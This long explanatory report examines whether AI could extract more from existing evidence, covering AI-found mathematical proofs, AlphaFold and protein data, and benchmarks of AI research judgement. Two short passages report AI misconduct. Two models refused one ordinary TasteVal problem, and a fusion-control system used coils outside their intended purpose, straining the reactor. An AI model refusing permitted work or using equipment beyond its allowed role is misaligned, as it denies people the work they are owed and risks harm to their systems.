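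Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 gives an overall failure rate, but not a rate for each kind of problem. Leech and colleagues add that the success rate for an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45 per cent, nearly five times as high, so the choice of problems may make a large difference. Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts.

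This is a serious gap for predicting which problem AI will solve next, but it matters less for judging what people had missed. However OpenAI made its selection, people had left these problems open, and a better reasoner could solve them with existing mathematics. Because of the selection, though, we cannot estimate how many of the remaining problems are like them.

The problem of selection mostly does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it was reasonable to ask whether AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still for a solution around 2035.

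However, people contributed more to this proof than to most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a journalist who contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with the months of expert-guided work behind Alpöge's result. Credit can be hard to divide in such cases. Epoch AI declined to count one problem as "solved by AI" because its authors said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and machine reasoning. This doesn't matter much for measuring how far human science falls short, since a mathematician working with an AI system can also count as a better reasoner.

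### How much depends on human mathematics?

AI models learned mathematics from people, and their proofs rely on human work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nobody could therefore have written the same proof in 1970, and part of the 167-year wait was for other mathematics to be developed. Some of the necessary ideas were only weeks old. Alpöge's timeline begins with a method that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

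In a fair comparison, this reliance doesn't count against the claim that people missed solutions. But it means the results don't show that an AI system could have developed number theory by itself or thought of the same questions. Nicholas Williams, also in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians have to identify good conjectures as well as solve them. The October release tested only the second skill, on problems that people had already judged worth solving.

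### Proof and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, objected to using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want. Auffinger (2026) takes a similar view in *Open problems, open mathematics*, but also expects AI to lead mathematicians to new questions.

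Mathematicians were quick to understand and build on the unit distance result. Alon and colleagues simplified the proof, replacing the model's large set of primes with a single one. Human mathematicians improved the bound within weeks, and related techniques helped solve other important problems within days. The Riemann proof is far harder to understand. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

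Understanding also affects how useful the results are. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of papers, they would find many new uses for them, some of them practical. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Until people or AI do this work, a large increase in the number of proved theorems may add much less to the rest of science than it could.

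Mathematicians' responses could also slow progress. Auffinger says some of his colleagues no longer want to post their papers online before publication, and that students are rushing theirs out for fear that somebody else will quickly complete a strategy they have outlined. Much of the AI success came from combining ideas that mathematicians had shared freely, so if they share less, both people and machines will have fewer ideas to combine.

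### What is still open

The model failed on more than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems. Some of these may need only a better idea, others may have no proof short enough for anyone to find, and a few may have no proof at all. We can't tell from the model's failure alone which kind a problem is. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Problems that the axioms can't settle are the nearest thing in mathematics to an evidence limit.

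The most famous open problem in computer science is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a related conjecture, VP versus VNP. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, says computer scientists had treated the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. Mowshowitz quotes a report that traders on a prediction market then put the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 at over 50 per cent, up from 5 per cent a week earlier. He thinks the jump was an overreaction, but that 5 per cent was too low.

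Experts also disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson wrote in November that for the first time he felt one was not far away. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. Computer scientists have shown that three broad families of methods cannot settle the question by themselves, though the result for one family assumes that strong encryption is possible. An AI system would therefore probably need a new kind of argument rather than another combination of familiar ones.

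## What does protein structure prediction show about unused data?

Most scientists, unlike mathematicians, need new observations to settle a conjecture. Protein structure prediction is a better test for other sciences than mathematics because its best methods learned from data that laboratories had already made public. If a new method gets much better answers from the same data, people had not been using all the evidence in it.

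### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, that folds into a shape, or structure, which largely determines what it does. Finding one structure by experiment takes months to years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that laboratories had found the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the sequences (the order of the amino acids) of billions. Experimenters deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. For more than 50 years, researchers have tried to predict structure from sequence alone.

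Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories are about to publish, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. CASP's targets are on average more difficult than a randomly chosen new structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

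The main score for a predicted structure runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that assessors find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its true position, then average the four percentages. A prediction with percentages of 30, 50, 80 and 100 scores 65. A prediction that scores about 90 is comparable in accuracy to an experiment.

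### Scores before and after AlphaFold 2

According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, prediction accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach. On the hardest targets, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Over all targets, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi reports that AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, and that scores for some structures rose from 20, which he calls nonsense, to almost 90.

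There is now little left to gain in predicting the structures of single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one team in the 2024 contest predicted each target's overall fold correctly. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in the backbone. AlphaFold 3 ranked 23rd in CASP's *TS Analysis* of that contest, but the winner's average score per target was just 0.2 standard deviations higher. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that by August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the team, which had largely accomplished its task.

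The latest contest, whose teams met in Rome at the end of November 2026, concentrated on harder problems, such as antibodies attached to their targets, RNA, and proteins with several shapes. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's supercomputing centre came first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team ran several prediction programs and selected the best of the resulting structures. The organisers wrote that the 2024 results suggested a plateau (CASP, 2026), and rankings alone don't show whether anyone has got past it. Outside the contest, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules such as drugs.

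### How AlphaFold 2 uses public data

To predict a structure, AlphaFold 2 goes through roughly these steps:

1. It searches public databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that each column shows one position in the protein.
2. It looks for pairs of positions that change together. If a positive amino acid touches a negative one, a mutation that reverses one charge weakens the contact, and a matching mutation in the other restores it. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together.
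3. It estimates how every pair of positions is arranged, and checks the pairs in groups of three. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart.
4. It places each amino acid in space, then feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it.
5. It estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

The network learned to predict protein structures from those in the Protein Data Bank. It can also use the known structure of a related protein as a guide. Jumper and colleagues then had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new network on these and the Protein Data Bank structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate without any new experiments.

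### The co-evolution idea since the 1990s

In 1994 several groups predicted which parts of a protein touch by looking for pairs of positions that change together. Their predictions were better than chance but not good enough to work out a whole structure, partly because data was scarce. Swiss-Prot, a leading database, had only about 40,000 sequences.

The other reason was a mistake in the analysis. Suppose position A touches B, B touches C, and each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.8. A and C can then have a correlation of 0.64 without touching. If D and E do touch but have a correlation of only 0.5, a researcher who ranks pairs by correlation will wrongly put A and C first. To avoid this, we have to ask how strongly A and C are linked once we allow for B. With three positions, the answer is:

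direct link between A and C = (*r*AC − *r*AB × *r*BC) ÷ √((1 − *r*AB²)(1 − *r*BC²))

Here *r* is the correlation between two positions. The numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, which is zero, so the false contact disappears. A real protein of 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs of positions, and each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so separating the direct links from the indirect ones takes many sequences.

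Alan Lapedes, a physicist at Los Alamos, and his colleagues proposed a solution of this kind in 1999. In 2002 they wrote a second paper that reported much better predictions, but they did not make it public until 2012. By then others had developed the approach independently. In 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and their colleagues used it to predict the structures of 15 proteins, with errors of 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least two thirds of each protein.

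| What AlphaFold 2 needed | When it became available |
|---|---|
| The idea that touching positions change together | By 1994 |
| A way to separate direct links from indirect ones | 1999, but few people used it before 2011 |
| 10,000 known structures | About 1999 |
| Enough related sequences | Around 2010 for large protein families, later for small ones |
| Modern neural network designs | 2015 to 2017 |

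### How much of the gain came from better reasoning?

The 2020 contest comes close to a fair comparison. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025) points out that all the teams could use the same 140,000 or so structures. They could also use the same public sequences. Yet AlphaFold 2's median error was about a third of its nearest rival's. The first AlphaFold had almost as much data in 2018, but scored nearly 30 points lower than AlphaFold 2 on the hardest targets.

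DeepMind had more computing power than its university rivals, but its lead probably came mainly from the design of its program. Within months of hearing DeepMind outline its method, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with much less computing power.

Another comparison measures how much AlphaFold 2 learns from each known structure. AlQuraishi's group built a copy of AlphaFold 2, called OpenFold, and trained it on small samples of the Protein Data Bank. With about 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 per cent of the usual training data, it still beat the first AlphaFold. The Protein Data Bank reached that size in the early 1990s. But OpenFold also used modern sequence databases, and its sample came from a much more varied archive than existed then.

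Sequences seem to be the scarcer kind of evidence. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and gains little from more than about 100. When DeepMind removed two large databases that include sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater, the average score fell by 6.1 points. Most targets' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. In the 2022 contest, many top teams solved some of the hardest targets by searching for more related sequences, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023).

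The best score on the hardest targets rose by about 47 points between 2016 and 2020. If newly available sequences added roughly 6 of those points, better methods and computing added the other 41, or nearly 90 per cent of the gain. The hardest targets probably depend more on extra sequences than the average target does, but even if the new sequences added 18 points, methods and computing would still account for about 60 per cent.

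Some of that 60 to 90 per cent may be an institutional shortfall. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, and few university laboratories can keep that many people on one problem for years. Some of it depended on experiments in computer science. Researchers had learned which neural networks work well largely by training them to recognise images and translate text, so a better reasoner in 2010 would have had to invent these designs without those results.

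The same reasoning ability achieves much less with less data, as RNA structure prediction shows. RNA molecules also fold into shapes, and skilled teams have applied deep learning to them, but the archive contains far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins. CASP's organisers report that deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures in 2024, and that both fail badly when no related structure is known.

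Protein structures are easier to predict partly because new proteins often resemble known ones. *Calpha* (2026) tested a language model on 200 protein structures released in early 2025. Retrieving the nearest structure from the training data scored 0.844 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. The best general AI systems also rely on existing data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that leading coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but did much worse when they couldn't.

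### What could people have predicted in 2010?

Marks and Sander's 2011 results are a good minimum for what a better reasoner could have achieved, because they used sequences that were nearly all public in 2010 and did not need neural networks or unusual computers. Such a reasoner could at least have worked out the rough shapes of many proteins from large families. Researchers had also occasionally succeeded with small proteins. In the 2004 contest, Baker's laboratory predicted the structure of one to within 1.5 ångströms, which the laboratory's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* describes as the first prediction of its kind.

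The data available in 2010 was probably enough to build AlphaFold 2 itself, though it would have worked well only for larger protein families. The archive had about 70,000 structures, probably more than enough, since OpenFold reached most of its accuracy when trained on only 10,000 chains. The main public database had roughly 12 million sequences, about a tenth as many as in 2018. If every family grew at the same rate, one with 1,000 known members in 2018 had about 100 in 2010, which is plenty for AlphaFold 2, but one with 200 had only about 20, which is too few.

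Computing power would have been a more serious problem. DeepMind's final training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores. Judging by its theoretical speed, the fastest supercomputer of 2010 would have needed about a month for the same run, and the team would have had to train many trial versions first. Nobody would have given a protein laboratory that much time on such a machine. A design that needed less computation, like RoseTTAFold, might have been possible, though it would still have needed a lot.

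The data available in 2010 could probably have supported accurate predictions for most large protein families and poor ones for many small families. Researchers could test this guess by training a copy of AlphaFold 2 on only the structures and sequences public at the end of 2010, then scoring it on proteins from later contests. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although it would take few resources compared with developing the original.

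### What was the gain worth?

Anyone can now look up a predicted structure for almost every known protein. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* notes that biologists who don't specialise in structures routinely show these predictions in talks. Another program, ESMFold2, has since added a vast open atlas of predictions (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

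Predictions have made some experiments easier. When crystallographers shine X-rays through a protein crystal, their detector records how bright the scattered waves are but not how the peaks of the waves line up. They can recover the missing information from a similar known structure, but without one they used to need extra experiments. Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues tried using AlphaFold predictions instead on 215 structures that other teams had solved with such experiments. An automatic procedure succeeded for 187 (87 per cent).

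The effect on research as a whole is harder to measure. In a study that DeepMind commissioned, the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 may not explain all of this difference, since the most active laboratories may also have been the quickest to adopt it. Hill and Stein avoided this problem by comparing proteins with and without a known structure. They found more basic research but no similar rise in early drug development. Knowing a protein's shape removes only one obstacle to a new drug, and clinical trials still take years.

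The predictions also have limits. Terwilliger's group found that about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold was most confident about were more than 2 ångströms out of place. Many proteins move between several shapes, but AlphaFold usually predicts one. When Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested it on proteins known to switch between two folds, 94 per cent of its predictions matched only one of the two folds. About a third of the amino acids in human proteins belong to regions with no fixed shape.

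Some of these limits come from the data. The Protein Data Bank consists mostly of static structures, and few experiments record how proteins move. Antibodies are hard to predict because each person's immune system makes new ones within weeks, so an antibody and its target have not evolved together long enough for their sequences to change in step.

AlphaFold also doesn't explain how a protein folds or how quickly. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) describes it as a computational advance on a well-understood problem, rather than a new scientific concept like natural selection. That is fair, but a better reasoner could get more from existing data without producing a new concept. The distinction matters more for judging where similar methods will work next, because in many fields scientists don't yet know what to predict.

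### Designs that people had overlooked

A machine can also search for new designs without an archive if it has a reliable simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote in 2014 to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program assembled virtual lasers, crystals and other parts at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and kept the useful ones as parts for later designs.

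Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning roughly that the two photons can share any of three colours. He expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a way to get ten. It had arranged the photons' paths so that all of them came from one crystal or all from the other, with no way to tell which, and this added a tenth possibility.

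The program had rediscovered a technique that Leonard Mandel's group published in 1991. Krenn hadn't known about the technique, and nobody had applied it to complex entanglement. As with Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, the connection had been available for more than 20 years. Krenn's team then extended the technique by hand. When they counted the ways to combine photon sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, a sequence already known in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. That led them to a new way of describing quantum experiments, which has since produced several more discoveries.

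Dharna and colleagues also describe a case where people had a good reason to avoid a design. DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an AI system to control the magnets that hold hot plasma inside a fusion reactor. The system surprised the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The system had no data on this strain. The physicists asked the team not to do this again, and the system learned to manage without those coils. An outsider who looked only at the reactor's physics, and didn't know about the strain, might have counted the unused coils as a missed opportunity.

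### Why few fields have an archive and a contest like these

The Protein Data Bank is useful for training because thousands of laboratories have answered the same kind of question and recorded their answers in the same format. At a common estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure, 140,000 structures cost about $14 billion. Collecting the data also required institutional reform, since many scientists published structures without sharing the coordinates until journals and funders made sharing mandatory. The sequences came from genome projects that mostly had other purposes.

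A contest also needs a score that people accept. Crystal structure prediction, which resembles protein structure prediction, aims to find how atoms arrange themselves in a material. Researchers usually count how many predictions match the real crystal within some tolerance, but *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) shows that the ranking of methods changes with the tolerance they choose. Because that choice is arbitrary, a team can't easily tell which ideas are working.

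In many other fields, answers arrive too slowly or remain in dispute. An economist who predicts the effect of a new policy may wait years for a result, and still can't observe what would have happened without the policy. CASP gets dozens of clear answers every two years because experimenters agree to let others predict their structures before publication. Its funding is not secure, though. In 2025 DeepMind made a one-time gift to keep the contest going for about 12 months, according to a STAT report quoted on a Baker Lab forum.

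## Do AI systems already choose experiments and questions better than people?

Machine learning is one of the easiest fields in which to compare how well people and AI systems choose experiments, because researchers can often test an idea within hours. In the most detailed comparison so far, the best AI model needed less than half as much computing as strong human experts to reach the same result. AI systems have done much worse on tests of choosing what to study, but those tests are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answers.

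### The TasteVal contest

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's eight problems themselves and keep them secret, so that no model can have seen a solution. They have published one similar problem that isn't in the test. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion, and a fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. The score depends on how well that model predicts good text in nine languages, weighted equally. But the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, and it includes spam, menus and cookie notices. A good researcher has to work out how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat the rare ones.

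People and AI models give their instructions to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the results without interpreting them. An attempt ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time, or after 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn then score the chosen solution on test data that the researcher has never seen.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. On each problem, an AI model's average result over six attempts is compared with the best expert attempt. This favours people, so a model that matches the best expert attempts is probably better than the typical expert.

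Having a separate agent do the coding doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote and ran its own code as when it only gave the instructions.

### Less computing, but only slightly better results

The main measure of success is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = hours the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach it

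If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. They combine results with a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as fast as the expert on one problem and takes four times as long on another gets an overall multiplier of 1.

They also compare final scores, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's solution.

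| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each problem | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

In the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight problems and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to attempt one of the problems, but excluding it for every model barely changed their results.

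Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend than about any single model. The best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The final score doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no similar acceleration.

The multiplier and the score can diverge because a solution gets harder to improve as it gets better. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 0.12 to the score, which is roughly what Opus 5.5's two results imply. Researchers with multipliers of 2, 4 and 8 would then score 1.12, 1.24 and 1.36, so quadrupling the multiplier from 2 to 8 would raise the score by only about 21%.

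The multiplier is more useful to an AI company short of computing power, but the final score is closer to the definition of headroom, because it measures how much more a better reasoner achieves with the same equipment. By that measure, Opus 5.5's improvement on the weak solution was only 14 per cent larger than the best expert's. But it could have matched the expert with half its computing power and used the other half on a different problem.

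Each attempt by an expert cost about 30 times more than one by a model, and models might do better still if they could spend that much. In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It read more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and set rules for when to abandon an experiment. Its computing efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, though this could be due to chance.

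### How the experts and the models worked

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment and rarely stopped one early because the idea wasn't working.

Experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable rarely repeated a run. This is risky because someone who tries 20 useless changes can expect the best of them to look about 1.9 standard deviations better than average by chance. The mistake probably did little harm here, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with precise scores. It would do much more harm in a field like psychology, where samples are small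 and results vary a lot.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict results, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, using each experiment's description and the scores before it. They measured the errors relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores when repeated.

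The best models are about halfway between those two figures. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction alone probably doesn't explain why the compute multiplier started doubling every three months.

The models did not invent any new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and classify 540 solutions from 18 models. Some solutions tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts, but none contained a new part. A check of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts found none either.

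The experts didn't invent anything in their final solutions either. They combined known parts in 72 per cent of them, tuned a recipe in 20 per cent and modified one in 8 per cent. But there were only 24 human attempts. If experts invented something one time in twenty, there would still be about a 29 per cent chance of seeing no inventions in that many attempts, so the comparison can't show whether people are more inventive than AI. Forty hours on one processor may also be too little for anyone to develop a new method.

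### Optimisation or taste?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures optimisation rather than taste. Somebody else has chosen the problem, decided what counts as success and provided a quick way to measure it, so the researcher only has to search for a higher score. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this, writing that the strongest solutions used no novel ideas and that progress has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization".

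The researchers hid the score on four of the problems to see how much the models depended on it. Each model was told only that a hidden score existed, and had to find another way to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had seen their scores, so the results also don't show how the models would compare with people who couldn't.

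The models compensated partly by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on held-out training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding how to measure success is part of designing research, so the newer model showed some skill beyond improving a given score.

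Much of what machine-learning researchers do is also "optimisation". The experts mostly combined known methods too, and the best models still did it with less computing. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, but the models' advantage still matters because many useful projects begin with a clear goal and a way to measure it.

Jaffe and Sherburn list other reasons why TasteVal could overstate AI's ability. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, the tasks use only one processor, far fewer than leading AI companies use, and nobody has to coordinate with other researchers. Progress may also slow if further gains require new ideas. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the setup in which each model works best, and AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill.

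### Four tests of harder choices

Tests published between August and November 2026 leave more of the choice to the model. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), AI agents read the records of real biology experiments and decide what to do next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI proposals in political science with a leading scholar's papers, in a test called SnyderBench. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish.

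| Test | Standard of correctness | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| LabBench | What the laboratory decided | Best agent met 40.8% of the criteria |
| TASTE | Which proposal a confident researcher preferred | Best model 60%, other researchers about 77% |
| SnyderBench | Which proposal graders preferred | Newest models had better designs but worse questions |
| IdeaTaste | What researchers published the following year | AI ideas matched at 18% of the human level |

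### Deciding what a laboratory should do next

LabBench has 20 tasks from drug discovery and genomics. Each agent sees only the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision, and Reilly and colleagues grade its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The five agents met 47 per cent of the criteria about what something was, but only 21 per cent of those about choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

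In one task, a compound that killed cells also strongly activated a signalling pathway, but no experiment had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints corrected the main decision in all five tasks where the researchers tried them.

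Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems right, but a large part of choosing an experiment is working out which consideration matters most, and the person who wrote the hint knew the answer and had already done that.

The low scores don't show that the agents are worse than biologists. The researchers reworked any task that an AI system solved too easily, which pushes scores down. They also graded agents against the laboratory's decision rather than against other biologists attempting the same task, and a laboratory may have had several good options. Forty-five per cent of the criteria were met by none of the agents, whereas we would expect about 15 per cent if all criteria were equally hard and the agents failed independently. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could criteria that record an arbitrary choice between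 good options. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, also offers to produce such tasks for others, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need them.

LabBench also differs from TasteVal in that its agents have to commit to a decision without any feedback, as biologists often do when an experiment takes weeks. A TasteVal researcher can make a poor choice, see the result and try something else more than 20 times. Models may be better at correcting their choices than at making the right one at the start.

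### Judging proposals in AI safety

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

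Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5, which did about as well as the best experts on TasteVal. Each score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, so the test doesn't reliably show which model judges best.

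Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift their preferences by as much as 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

The 77 per cent figure for people applies only to the selected pairs. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion helped partly because some people had misread a proposal. So for a typical pair, the experts had no shared judgement for a model to match. One reason may be that the same model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs probably differed little in quality.

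### Better designs for less interesting questions

Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics that posed an important question about cause and effect and had a convincing way to answer it. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers as examples, all by Jim Snyder, a prominent political economist who had supervised Hall's PhD. PhD candidates and AI graders compared each proposal with a shortened version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which.

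Graders preferred GPT-4's research design only 9 per cent of the time. From January 2026, nearly all the leading models beat Snyder's published designs. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Newer models looked for natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who is affected.

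This is impressive, but the comparison favours the models in two ways. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. He also had to carry out his studies with data he could get, while a proposal can look convincing even if the data it needs is unavailable.

Graders thought the models' questions would teach political scientists substantially less than Snyder's. Hall and Myers wonder whether the models lack taste or whether "quality" means very little for such questions, since the human graders didn't consistently agree about it. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, though this can't directly explain the graders' choices, because they didn't know who had written each proposal.

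Low agreement between graders is also compatible with a real difference. If each grader independently preferred Snyder's question 65 per cent of the time, two graders would agree on only about 55 per cent of pairs. That is close to the 50 per cent expected if they chose at random, but over many pairs they would still clearly favour Snyder's questions. His highly cited papers are also a demanding standard, because other political scientists have already judged them important.

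### What researchers did the following year

Zhong and colleagues gave six models access to papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers from 2026, using a language model to judge whether the problem, motivation, approach and research plan matched. The "human level" is how well the 2026 papers matched one another.

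The proposals reached 26 per cent of this level in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas. They matched human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. For example, one human paper reduced the overhead of swapping parts of a large model in and out of memory by retraining the component that selects them. One AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap.

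A model's idea can be good even if it doesn't match a human one. People working in the same field read one another's new papers, which the models couldn't do, so we would expect human papers to resemble each other more. Llama 4 Scout, an old model, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

Those ratings are more informative than the matching scores. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without knowing the source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was largest for expected success (50 against 71), and larger still for proposals that matched no human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities people have overlooked.

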